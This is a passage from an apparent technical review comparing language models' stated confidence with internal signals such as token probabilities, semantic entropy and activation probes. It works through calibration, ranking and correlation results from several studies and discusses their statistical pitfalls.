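Suppose model A gives its answers token probabilities of 0.5 or 0.6 and states a confidence of 0.6 or 0.7, with all four combinations equally common. Model B has token probabilities of 0.8 or 0.9 and states a confidence of 0.9 or 1.0, also with all four combinations equally common. Within each model the correlation is zero, so a user of either model learns nothing about an answer's token probability from the stated confidence. But B averages 0.3 higher than A on both scores, so the pooled correlation is 0.90 (the covariance of the group means, 0.0225, divided by the total variance of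 each score, 0.025). Correlating only the two models' averages gives 1.

In the author-age study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across six frontier models. Stated confidence predicted which model had given an answer far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Any internal score that also happened to be higher in the more confident models would correlate with stated confidence when data from all the models were pooled.

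Combining right and wrong answers can also raise the correlation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* asked Qwen2.5-7B to check its first answers and measured the difference in log-probability between confirming and rejecting each one. This verification score correlated with stated confidence at 0.54 overall, but at only 0.37 among right answers and 0.46 among wrong ones. Some of the overall correlation therefore comes from both scores tending to be higher for right answers. That part is useful, because a confidence score should separate right answers from wrong ones. Differences between models or tasks don't help in the same way, because someone deciding which of one model's answers to check on one task needs the correlation within that model and task.

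### Token probability in early models

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared stated confidence with token probability in GPT-3, two of its successors, GPT-4 and two small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and riddles. The internal score was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. In a separate prompt, the researchers then gave the model the question, the options and its answer, and asked for one of six labels from "Very Certain" to "Very Uncertain". The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model" because they worried that a model would favour an answer it recognised as its own.

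| Model | Spearman correlation over five datasets |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| InstructGPT-3 with RLHF | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | −0.05 to 0.07 |

Agreement rises steadily from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which suggests that tuning and scale both help, but the releases differed in other ways and the design doesn't isolate either factor. Kumar and colleagues offer the link between agreement and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only as a working hypothesis. They also mark every correlation as statistically significant, including one of 0.00, which is hard to believe.

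A rank correlation of 0.4 still allows large disagreements between token probability and stated confidence. GPT-4 answered "teeth" with a token probability of 0.69 when asked where one would worry about finding a cavity, then rated the answer "Very Certain". It picked "School" with a probability of 0.99 when asked where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten, but gave a confidence rating of only 0.20. The low rating is sensible because the question has no single right answer, and the high probability may mean only that the other options were worse.

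### Thirty models, base and tuned

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 16 base and 14 tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model chose from fixed options on eight classification tasks and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The internal score was again the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so the options' probabilities add to 1.

Token probability and stated confidence, each averaged within a setting (one combination of task, model and prompt), correlated at 0.48 across settings. The question-by-question correlation within each setting averaged only 0.135, so the two scores shared about 2% of their variance in a typical setting. By the bound for two correlations, agreement this weak guarantees a positive correlation between stated confidence and correctness only if token probability correlates with correctness above 0.99.

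Much of the 0.48 comes from mixing two kinds of model. Tuned models tend to be higher on both scores, with an average token probability of about 0.88, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for base models. Within each kind, the correlation across settings is much weaker:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of setting averages | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Mean item-level correlation | 0.118 | 0.172 |
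| Distance between the two scores | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Tuned models have a lower correlation in the top row but a higher one in the item-level row below it. Both can be true because the top row compares average reported confidence with average token probability across settings, while the item-level row measures whether the two scores rise and fall together within a setting. The item-level row is the relevant one for individual answers. Its difference could easily be chance (p = 0.054), but the increase in calibration error is very unlikely to be (p below 0.0000001). On this evidence, tuning made reports clearly less accurate and may have made them agree slightly better with token probability.

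Item-level correlation tended to rise with size among base models but was flat or fell among instruction-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how widely the scores were spread. Small base models mostly reported 8 or 10, while larger ones used more of the scale. In larger tuned models, the token probabilities bunched near 1. A correlation needs variation in both scores, so either kind of bunching lowers it. A size trend may therefore reflect saturation or noisy reporting as much as any change in what the model represents.

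The evidence on size is also limited, even with 30 models. Nearly all have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the sample includes at most three sizes of any version of a family. Correlations can differ as much between versions as between sizes. The mean correlation fell from 0.34 for Qwen2.5 to 0.22 for the newer Qwen3, and the 14B base model's confidence reports became less varied. In a regression that controlled for family, version, task and the spread of both scores, each extra billion parameters was associated with a correlation about 0.011 higher. If the relationship is linear, the correlation would be roughly 0.12 higher for a 14B model than for a 3B model.

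### Easy tasks and Ruin Names

Larger models also tend to find the same tasks easier, so a size trend could partly be a difficulty trend. Zhang and colleagues checked whether agreement is higher on easier tasks. Guessing gets half the answers right on a two-option task and a quarter on a four-option one, so they adjusted accuracy for chance:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Adjusted accuracy accounts for the number of options, K, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. Agreement rose with adjusted accuracy across the eight tasks (slope 0.36), but the 95% interval runs from −0.84 to 1.56, so the data don't establish the direction of the relationship.

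The main exception is Ruin Names, where agreement was high but accuracy was relatively low. One item asks for a humorous edit of "the rolling stones", with options including "the polling stones", which is a joke, and "tce rolling stones", which is only a misspelling. For Qwen2.5-14B, the item-level correlation on Ruin Names was 0.45 with one prompt and 0.41 with another, compared with 0.12 and 0.04 on Temporal Sequences, a test of reasoning about times. Without Ruin Names, the slope becomes 1.07 and statistically significant.

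There is only weak evidence that models report more faithfully on easier tasks. Leaving out the task that doesn't fit is a weak basis for a rule, and Zhang and colleagues present it only as a sensitivity check. When they estimated the slope separately for each combination of model and prompt, 30 of 45 slopes were positive, but the average was 0.03.

### The choice of internal score

Open-ended questions have no single option whose probability can serve as the internal score, so Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers. They reversed its sign so that higher values mean more consistent answers, then compared it with the average confidence stated across those samples. They used two datasets, TriviaQA, which has trivia questions, and CoQA, which has questions about a passage.

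Instruction tuning had a much clearer effect here. The tuned model had a higher correlation than its base model in nine of the ten Llama and Mistral pairs on TriviaQA, and in nine of the ten on CoQA. The average correlation rose from about 0.19 to 0.40 on TriviaQA and from −0.03 to 0.08 on CoQA. Larger models showed no sign of higher correlations. The highest correlation for any tuned model on TriviaQA was 0.59, for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model tested.

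The prompts may partly explain the low correlations for base models. The example answers in the prompts had randomly chosen confidence scores, such as 10, 1, 0 and 4 in one CoQA prompt. A base model continues the pattern it is given, which here was arbitrary confidence, while a tuned model also had an instruction to follow. The base models may therefore have copied the examples rather than lacked the information.

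The choice of score can even reverse the sign of the correlation. For Qwen2.5-14B on QQP, which tests whether two questions are paraphrases, stated confidence correlated at 0.58 with token probability and at −0.36 with reversed entropy over the options. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture different aspects of reliability. But they measured stated confidence differently for the entropy correlation, asking the model to rate every option separately and averaging the ratings. This averaging may explain the negative correlation, because a model that is sure of one option should rate it high and the others low, so the average need not rise with certainty and could well fall.

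*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) found little or no correlation between stated confidence and either token probability or entropy in machine translation. The study used Aya23 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 to translate from English into five languages, and asked for confidence in individual words or tokens. Often several words would be good translations and the probability is split among them, so a low token probability doesn't have to mean an error.

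Human annotators had marked the errors, so Marashian and colleagues could also test how accurately each signal detected them. Stated confidence and the internal scores did about equally well, though neither did very well. For Llama, the best average F1 score (which combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct) was 0.17 for stated confidence and 0.13 for entropy. For Aya23, it was 0.13 for both. Two signals can therefore be about equally accurate but hardly correlate, as the bound on correlations allows.

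### Changing the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding short remarks before the question changed the agreement between stated confidence and token probability in three 7B and 8B models. Some remarks praised the model ("Your last answer was perfect"), some criticised it, and some were irrelevant, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. If stated confidence followed token probability closely, the remarks should make little difference to this agreement.

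| Added text | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Item-level correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to report the model's own probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Criticism raised stated confidence, which is odd if the models were responding to its meaning. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect than criticism, so much of the change may come from any extra text at the start. The increases were small, at most 0.4 points on the scale, but the correlation fell by a third to a half. Asking the model to match its report to the probabilities from its final layer did not significantly change either figure.

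The scores in the worked examples also affect the correlation. When both examples for a base model had the same confidence score, its reports bunched together and the correlation fell. A very high example score pushed reports towards 8 to 10, which also lowered the correlation. Two scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked best. Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts for their main comparison partly because they gave high correlations on three of the eight tasks in the reported results, so the average of 0.135 is, if anything, too high.

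Asking a model to report its confidence can also slightly change the internal score measured alongside the report. The average token probability of base models was 0.62 without the request and 0.57 or 0.60 with it, depending on the prompt. Their accuracy didn't change, and tuned models showed no significant difference.

### Two probes in one model

Miao and Ungar looked for both confidence signals in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, rather than in token probability, which is a single number from the end of the network. One probe predicted the share of right answers, using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer. The other predicted stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04.

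Such weights can still give scores that rise and fall together. Dividing the covariance of the two scores by both standard deviations gives their correlation:

r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Take just two activations, each with a variance of 1, and suppose that they correlate at 0.8. If one probe has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each reads a single activation. The weights have a cosine of 0, but the scores correlate at 0.8. The reverse can happen too. Weights of (1, 0) and (1, −1.25) have a cosine of 0.62, and their scores don't correlate at all.

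We would also expect a cosine near zero between two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. It is weak evidence of separation, because when many activations carry overlapping information, probes with different weights can predict about equally well.

Miao and Ungar recognise that comparing single directions could miss shared structure, and they give better evidence in an appendix. They extracted ten directions for each signal, then removed the accuracy directions from the activations. A new probe for stated confidence still reached 96% to 99% of the original R² (the share of variance explained). Removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its original R². Most of what predicts one signal is therefore not needed to predict the other.

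They also used canonical correlation analysis, which takes a weighted sum of each of two sets of directions and chooses the weights so that the two sums' scores correlate most. Unlike the cosine, this accounts for the spread of the activations. With five directions for each signal, the correlation peaked at 0.40, at layer 6, and was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, so the overlap is limited but not zero. The correlation between the two original probe scores could be lower, since the method picks the best-matched pair.

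Miao and Ungar's other main result is that the alignment between the confidence and accuracy directions depends on the prompt. They used a simpler method here, subtracting the average activation for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases to get the confidence direction, and doing the same with low and high accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When it asked the model to rate its confidence and also solve the problem, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that working on a hard problem produces activity that the model wrongly reports as confidence.

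The name may be misleading. Their joint prompt asks for the confidence rating before the solution, and they describe taking activations from the end of the prompt throughout. At that point the model has been told to solve the problem but has not written any reasoning, so the reversal could be an effect of the instructions. These cosines also can't be compared directly with the 0.04, because a difference between averages depends on how the activations vary together. In the example with two activations correlated at 0.8, the probes' weights are at right angles and their scores correlate at 0.8. The average activations for high and low scores would differ along roughly (1, 0.8) for one probe and (0.8, 1) for the other, and those two directions have a cosine of 0.98.

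Miao and Ungar then steered the models' reports by building a vector from prompts that encouraged high or low confidence and adding it to the activations at different strengths. For Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, average stated confidence went from 65% without steering to 23% at one extreme and 99% at the other. Vectors from base models also worked on their tuned versions. When they set the strength for each question so that the report would match the accuracy probe's prediction, the ECE on mathematics fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The steering produced this agreement, and the reports became more accurate because the probe's predictions were good.

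### When tuning appears to help

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports more favourable results from training. It compares Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options, measured in a separate pass where the model only answers the question. The base model's stated confidence already matched this uncertainty better than chance. The match improved after instruction tuning, and again after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights. Training also aligned the directions for reported confidence and answer certainty, whereas Miao and Ungar found nearly perpendicular directions.

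In the two findings about directions, Miao and Ungar's probe predicts whether the model will be right, while the ICML study looks at how certain the model is of its answer. A model can be certain of a misconception, so a direction for stated confidence could align closely with certainty but hardly at all with accuracy. Miao and Ungar also measured their angles in a base model from a different family, and the ICML study describes a relationship that grows stronger with training.

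The conflict with Zhang and colleagues is smaller than their pooled figures suggest. Their correlations for tuned models are near zero only when they compare averages across settings. Their item-level correlations are slightly higher after tuning, and in their semantic-entropy test Llama-3.1-8B's correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.32 on TriviaQA and from −0.02 to 0.16 on CoQA. The ICML study shows that fine-tuning on self-evaluation tasks can produce further gains, but ordinary instruction tuning doesn't include such tasks, so users shouldn't expect those gains from a typical tuned model.

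One of those tasks was the Delegate Game, in which the model either answers a question or delegates it. Fine-tuning on this game improved the match between stated confidence and uncertainty. The training labels were only "answer" and "delegate", so the improvement can't come just from imitating confidence numbers. The earlier *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) compared delegation with stated confidence across a range of models, controlling for surface cues to a question's difficulty. In most cases, the decision to delegate was more closely related to the entropy of the model's answers than its stated confidence was. A weak correlation between stated confidence and an internal score may therefore understate how much of the information in that score a model can use when it has to act.

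Better agreement after tuning would not necessarily make stated confidence more accurate, because tuning can also distort the internal score. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the ECE of token probability was 0.13 to 0.14 for base models and 0.29 for tuned models, almost the same as the ECE of the tuned models' stated confidence. A tuned model whose stated confidence matched its token probabilities perfectly would still have been badly overconfident.

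## Probes and reports scored against the right answers

Researchers who score probes and reports against the same answer key usually find that the probes do better, and some conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right but doesn't report it. On factual questions, there is fairly good evidence that probes are better than reports at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The probes' better calibration is less impressive, because experimenters fit probes to correctness labels but usually ask the model for its confidence without giving it such feedback.

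### Ranking answers and getting the numbers right

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* shows why the two parts of accuracy need separate tests. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to predict news events. It is given a question, usually with five retrieved articles, then reasons and outputs an answer and a probability that the answer is right. It attempted each of the 302 test questions ten times. The probe uses layer 21 activations from the whole text up to the end of the reasoning. It is slightly more complex than a plain linear probe because it takes a weighted sum of measures of how the activations vary together across tokens.

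For this model, the probe and the stated probability were about equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability.

Most of the calibration error in the verbal reports came from stated probabilities above 0.5. A lookup table could correct much of it by replacing each stated probability with the share of such forecasts that came true, so that 0.93 becomes 0.70. The forecasts would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would hardly change while the ECE fell. Building the table requires forecasts with known outcomes, as does fitting the probe. In the paper's main comparison, the stated probabilities separated right from wrong as well as the probe did, so that comparison doesn't show that "internal activations contain more information than what the model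 is able to verbalize", as the paper concludes.

The probe's calibration also depended on its design. Another type of probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, ranked forecasts well but was persistently overconfident. The team appears to have chosen the layer and position using results on the test questions, which would make the probe look slightly better than it is.

The same team tested two general-purpose models that had not been trained as forecasters:

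| Model | Probe AUROC | Report AUROC | Probe ECE | Report ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Here the probe is better on both measures. Some of the reasoning contained a draft answer or a probability, which the probe could pick up. Excluding those cases, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash with a 95% interval that just includes zero. Eternis-Forecaster's reports ranked forecasts as well as the probe did, possibly because the model was trained on questions with known outcomes, but the models differ in other ways too.

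Kale compared probes and reports in five open models on factual recall, logic and mathematics, both before and after the models answered. The table gives the reports' average scores and how much the best probe layer's scores differed from them. Lower ECE is better.

| Subject and time | Report ECE | Change with probe | Report AUROC | Change with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, before | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.61 | +0.11 |
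| Factual, after | 0.27 | −0.17 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| Logic, before | 0.38 | −0.20 | 0.55 | +0.09 |
| Logic, after | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.59 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics, before | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.59 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics, after | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | +0.07 |

The probes do better than the reports in every row, though only slightly on mathematics when confidence is measured before the answer. These are open models of modest size, and reports aren't always poorly calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence on factual questions had an ECE of 0.08 after answering, about as good as the open models' probes. Claude has no matching probe score because it is a closed model.

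### Before the answer and after it

In Kale's data, a probe that read only the question had a higher AUROC than the report made after the answer in all three subjects, even though such a probe can't detect a slip in the answer. The probe scored about 0.72 against the report's 0.66 on facts, and 0.64 against 0.59 on logic. On mathematics the probe led by only about 0.02, and the report was slightly better calibrated.

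Probes applied after the answer do better still, but they require the model to write an answer first, which takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute. Kale therefore trained a second predictor on the activations from before the answer, to predict the later probe's score rather than whether the answer was right. On facts it reached an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary early probe and 0.756 for the later one. Its gain over the ordinary early probe was larger on logic (0.628 to 0.696) and smaller on mathematics (0.634 to 0.652). Much of what the later probe detects on factual and logical questions could therefore be predicted before the model began to answer.

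Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, relied entirely on activations from before the answer. They took the activations at the last token of each question, in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and built the simplest possible probe. They averaged the activations for questions the model later got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), and scored a new question by its position along the line between the two averages:

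score = (h − μ)ᵀw / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ is the midpoint of μ₁ and μ₀

The score is not a probability, so this probe has an AUROC but no ECE. The team fitted it only to trivia questions and tested it on other sets. For comparison, they asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100% and trained a separate predictor on the text of the trivia questions, without access to the model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

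| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

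Outside GSM8K, the probe beat stated confidence in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 and the probe had 0.835.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. Those questions had lower probe scores than the ones the models tried to answer and got wrong. When asked for birth years, Mistral-7B declined to answer for a member of the German royal family, and the probe score was low. It confidently gave A. A. Milne's as 1892 instead of 1882, and the score was high. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the low scores for "I don't know" replies as a sign that the probe measures something like confidence. The evidence is partly circular, because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when fitting the probe, which pushes the scores for those questions down. But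 this doesn't require them to score below other wrong answers, so there probably is some link between the score and confidence. These replies are also reports of uncertainty, and an experimenter who collects only percentages would miss them.

### After a user objects

A probe can score better than a model's reported confidence early in a conversation and worse later in the same conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B answered 195 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The user then said the answer was wrong and offered a plausible but incorrect alternative, and the model answered again. The probe uses last-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens. It was fitted only to first answers, and the figures below are for questions not used to fit it.

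| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Before the objection, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones well, while stated confidence hardly separated them at all. After the objection, stated confidence separated them better than the probe did. The probe was better calibrated both before and after, with a lower expected calibration error (ECE).

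The report's ECE fell, but its calibration did not really improve. Before the objection, this model was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 0.28 and 59% of its answers right. After the objection, the average was 0.10 and 44% were right, so the average gap grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34.

The paper attributes the probe's decline to wrong answers that the model keeps. The probe's score for these answers rose by 0.27 on average after the objection, although they were no more correct than before. The score fell when the model gave up a right answer. On this account, the probe gives higher scores to answers the model sticks to, and it predicted correctness in the first turn because the model's firmly held answers were more often right.

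This explanation has good support in only two models. On held-out questions where the user simply asked again, the probe's score for wrong answers the model kept rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. In four other models, the change was close to zero, negative, or dependent on the user's message. The result is still a warning about using a probe in conditions other than those it was fitted in, even when the questions are the same.

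### Mathematical questions

The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fails on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps. The same probe works on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone aren't the obstacle. Stated confidence also fails on GSM8K.

Suppose Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence on GSM8K had a correlation of a = 0.9 with the probe's score. The probe's AUROC for this model is 0.499, so its correlation with correctness, b, is about zero. When b = 0, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness must lie within ±√(1 − a²), which here is −0.44 to 0.44. The close agreement would therefore not be evidence that stated confidence is higher on right answers, and it would limit how accurate stated confidence could be, whereas there would be no such limit if the two were uncorrelated.

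The probe fails partly because it doesn't transfer well from trivia to word problems. A probe and cut-off fitted to GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for the version fitted to trivia. These figures must give right and wrong answers equal weight, because some of the models got under 15% of the problems right. The activations contain some information about success on word problems, but the trivia probe's weights don't pick it up.

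A probe can do much better when it is read later and fitted to mathematics. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* fitted one to Qwen3-8B's activations at the last token before its final answer, using about 4,000 problems from the MATH dataset. On 580 attempts at AMC and AIME competition problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a score based on the probabilities of the response's tokens. AIME problems are harder than AMC problems, so part of the probe's result may come from detecting which competition a problem came from.

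A probe can also be extremely accurate about something other than the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models with 3 to 8 billion parameters arithmetic problems of two to four steps, with an earlier step already filled in. In some versions they planted an error in that step, for example by adding one to the correct result or multiplying it by ten. They fitted a probe to predict whether the text contained a planted error.

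The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 in all five set-ups, and it still worked on types of error left out of its training. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, collapsed to the two ends, and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often. Goel and colleagues describe this as "knowing but not saying".

Yet the probe didn't predict wrong final answers either. On problems with a planted error, some models recovered and some didn't, and the probe's ability to tell these cases apart was close to chance. This may be because it gives nearly every corrupted problem a high score, which leaves no differences to rank by. A probe fitted to the final answers might do better. The comparison here is between a measure of whether an earlier step is wrong and a report about the answer, so a model that noticed and corrected the error should be confident even though the earlier step was wrong.

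The difference also matters in practice. When the probe detected an error, Goel and colleagues tried telling the model to check its work or having it redo the earlier step. Both methods made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Generating several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score worked better, but on Llama-3.1-8B it corrected only four answers and made none wrong.

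### What the labels give the probe

The labels used to fit a correctness probe record which of the model's past answers were right, and the model usually doesn't get this record before it states its confidence. If the probe scores better than the stated confidence, the model may have failed to report something it had access to, or the probe may have had information the model lacked.

The simplest such information is how often the model is right on this set of questions. ECE can never be lower than the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers:

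ECE ≥ |average confidence − share right|

Overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another on the right-hand side, but not in the ECE. A probe learns the share of right answers from its training labels. A model that has to guess that share can have a large ECE even if it ranks its answers perfectly by confidence.

Kale's balanced samples, in which neither right nor wrong answers exceed 65%, may increase this handicap. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and always states 90% confidence, which is perfect calibration. If the experimenter then removes right answers until they make up 65% of the sample, the same reports have an ECE of 0.25. A probe fitted to the balanced sample learns the 65% rate, but the model gets no hint of it from the prompts. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it compares right answers with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each.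 The AUROC gains of 0.05 to 0.15 in his table are therefore better evidence than the gains in ECE.

A fairer test of calibration also uses labelled answers to adjust the reports, by converting stated confidence into observed accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* did this in its competition mathematics test, for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The converted reports were slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. The probe was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative.

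The objection applies to ranking as well as calibration, because labels help a probe find which of several thousand activations go with right answers, while converting a report's numbers can't repair its ranking. In *Not One Belief*, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the 200 or so questions used to fit it and 0.848 on held-out ones. Held-out testing removes the effect of memorising from the score, but not the effect of what the probe has legitimately learned about which topics and question types the model tends to get wrong.

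The text-only predictor, which had labels and the wording of the question but nothing from inside the model, beat the probe on trivia in five of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.804 for the probe and 0.502 for stated confidence. Since this predictor outperformed stated confidence by even more than the probe did, the probe's advantage over stated confidence on trivia is not evidence that the model had information it didn't report.

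Internal scores that need no correctness labels avoid the objection. In *Not One Belief*, before the user objected, P(True) and the likelihood of the answer both had an AUROC of 0.852, slightly above the fitted probe and far above the 0.564 for stated confidence. Kumaran's token probabilities also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, and rescaling them didn't affect that ranking. In these models, labels can't be the whole explanation for the gap in discrimination. P(True) is especially useful evidence because, like stated confidence, it comes from asking the model about its answer. The model's probabilities for "True" and "False" carried information that the number it stated did not.

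### Probes on new kinds of question

Defenders of probes can also test the probe on subjects for which it had no labels. If its success came from learning which trivia topics a model is bad at, it should fail on questions about cities or sums. The text-only predictor largely does. It has the best score on trivia but falls well behind the probe on cities, and to chance or below on arithmetic. Excluding GSM8K, the trivia probe beat the text-only predictor in 23 of 24 comparisons on new question sets, and it also beat stated confidence in 23 of 24. The probe therefore uses information in the activations that is useful beyond trivia and that the text-only predictor doesn't capture.

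The probe also needs few labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report robust results from as few as 160 trivia questions, and about 2,560 were enough to match the results from the full set of nearly 50,000. That makes it harder to attribute the probe's success to a large record of past answers, though the probe still learned from at least 160 graded answers and the model had none.

The reply has limits even on factual questions. Probes fitted to one of the narrower datasets, such as medals, didn't always work on the others, and their weights were mostly at right angles to each other. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that some of these probes use cues specific to the dataset. *Not One Belief* also cites Orgad and colleagues, whose truthfulness probes generalised poorly across datasets. Training on a varied dataset like trivia seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe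 will transfer.

Good ranking on new questions doesn't ensure good calibration either. For the forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, still lower than the stated probability's 0.178. Kale's transfer tests are harsher. The table shows the average ECE of probes read before the answer and fitted to 500 examples, alongside that of the models' own reports.

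| Source of confidence | ECE |
|---|---|
| Probe fitted to the same dataset | 0.23 |
| Probe fitted to other datasets in the same subject | 0.31 |
| Probe fitted to a different subject | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence before the answer | 0.35 |

These averages come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the probe loses most of its advantage over the report when it is trained on labels from another dataset, and it does far worse than the report when it is trained on another subject. With 25 training examples instead of 500, the probe does worse than the report even on another dataset in the same subject (0.41). The predictors trained on the later probe's scores did a little better within a subject (0.27), but they also failed across subjects.

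An ECE of 0.60 is very bad. If the test sets were balanced like the others, a constant confidence of 50% would have scored 0.15 at most. Kale gives only ECE for these transfers, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't measure calibration in theirs, so a probe might still rank answers usefully in a new subject even if its probabilities become meaningless. Checking this would require a new set of graded answers from that subject, which an experimenter could also use to recalibrate the model's reports.

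## Control experiments on why a probe and a report agree

If a model's stated confidence follows a probe's score, the model may be reporting its own internal state. The report would count as privileged access if it contained information that a reader of the text lacks. But the two could also match for other reasons. Both might depend on how hard the question looks, or the report might fit another model's state just as well. The report might follow a broader state that happens to vary with the probed one, and asking for the report might change that state. The probe might also be picking up something trivial. Researchers have controls for all of these possibilities, but have mostly run them on reports about things other than confidence.

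### Difficulty that shows in the text

Suppose a probe score and a stated confidence each correlate at 0.7 with how hard the question looks, and nothing else connects them. They will then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An experimenter who has a measure of difficulty, D, can remove its contribution with a partial correlation:

r(V, P given D) = (r(V, P) − r(V, D) · r(P, D)) / √((1 − r(V, D)²)(1 − r(P, D)²))

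In this example, the partial correlation between the report (V) and the probe score (P) is zero, as it should be. But the formula removes only the difficulty that the experimenter measured. If that measure correlates at 0.8 with how hard the question looks, it correlates at only 0.56 with both the report and the probe score, and the partial correlation is 0.26. A small partial correlation may therefore result from an imperfect control.

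A more direct check tests whether the text alone predicts the internal quantity. The possibility that it does became the main objection to an experiment by Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences about moral and immoral acts, averaged the activations over each sentence, and took a weighted sum of the result. They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on whether its sum was high or low. They then put labelled sentences in a prompt and asked the model to label a new one. The labels didn't indicate what they stood for, so the model had to infer this from the examples.

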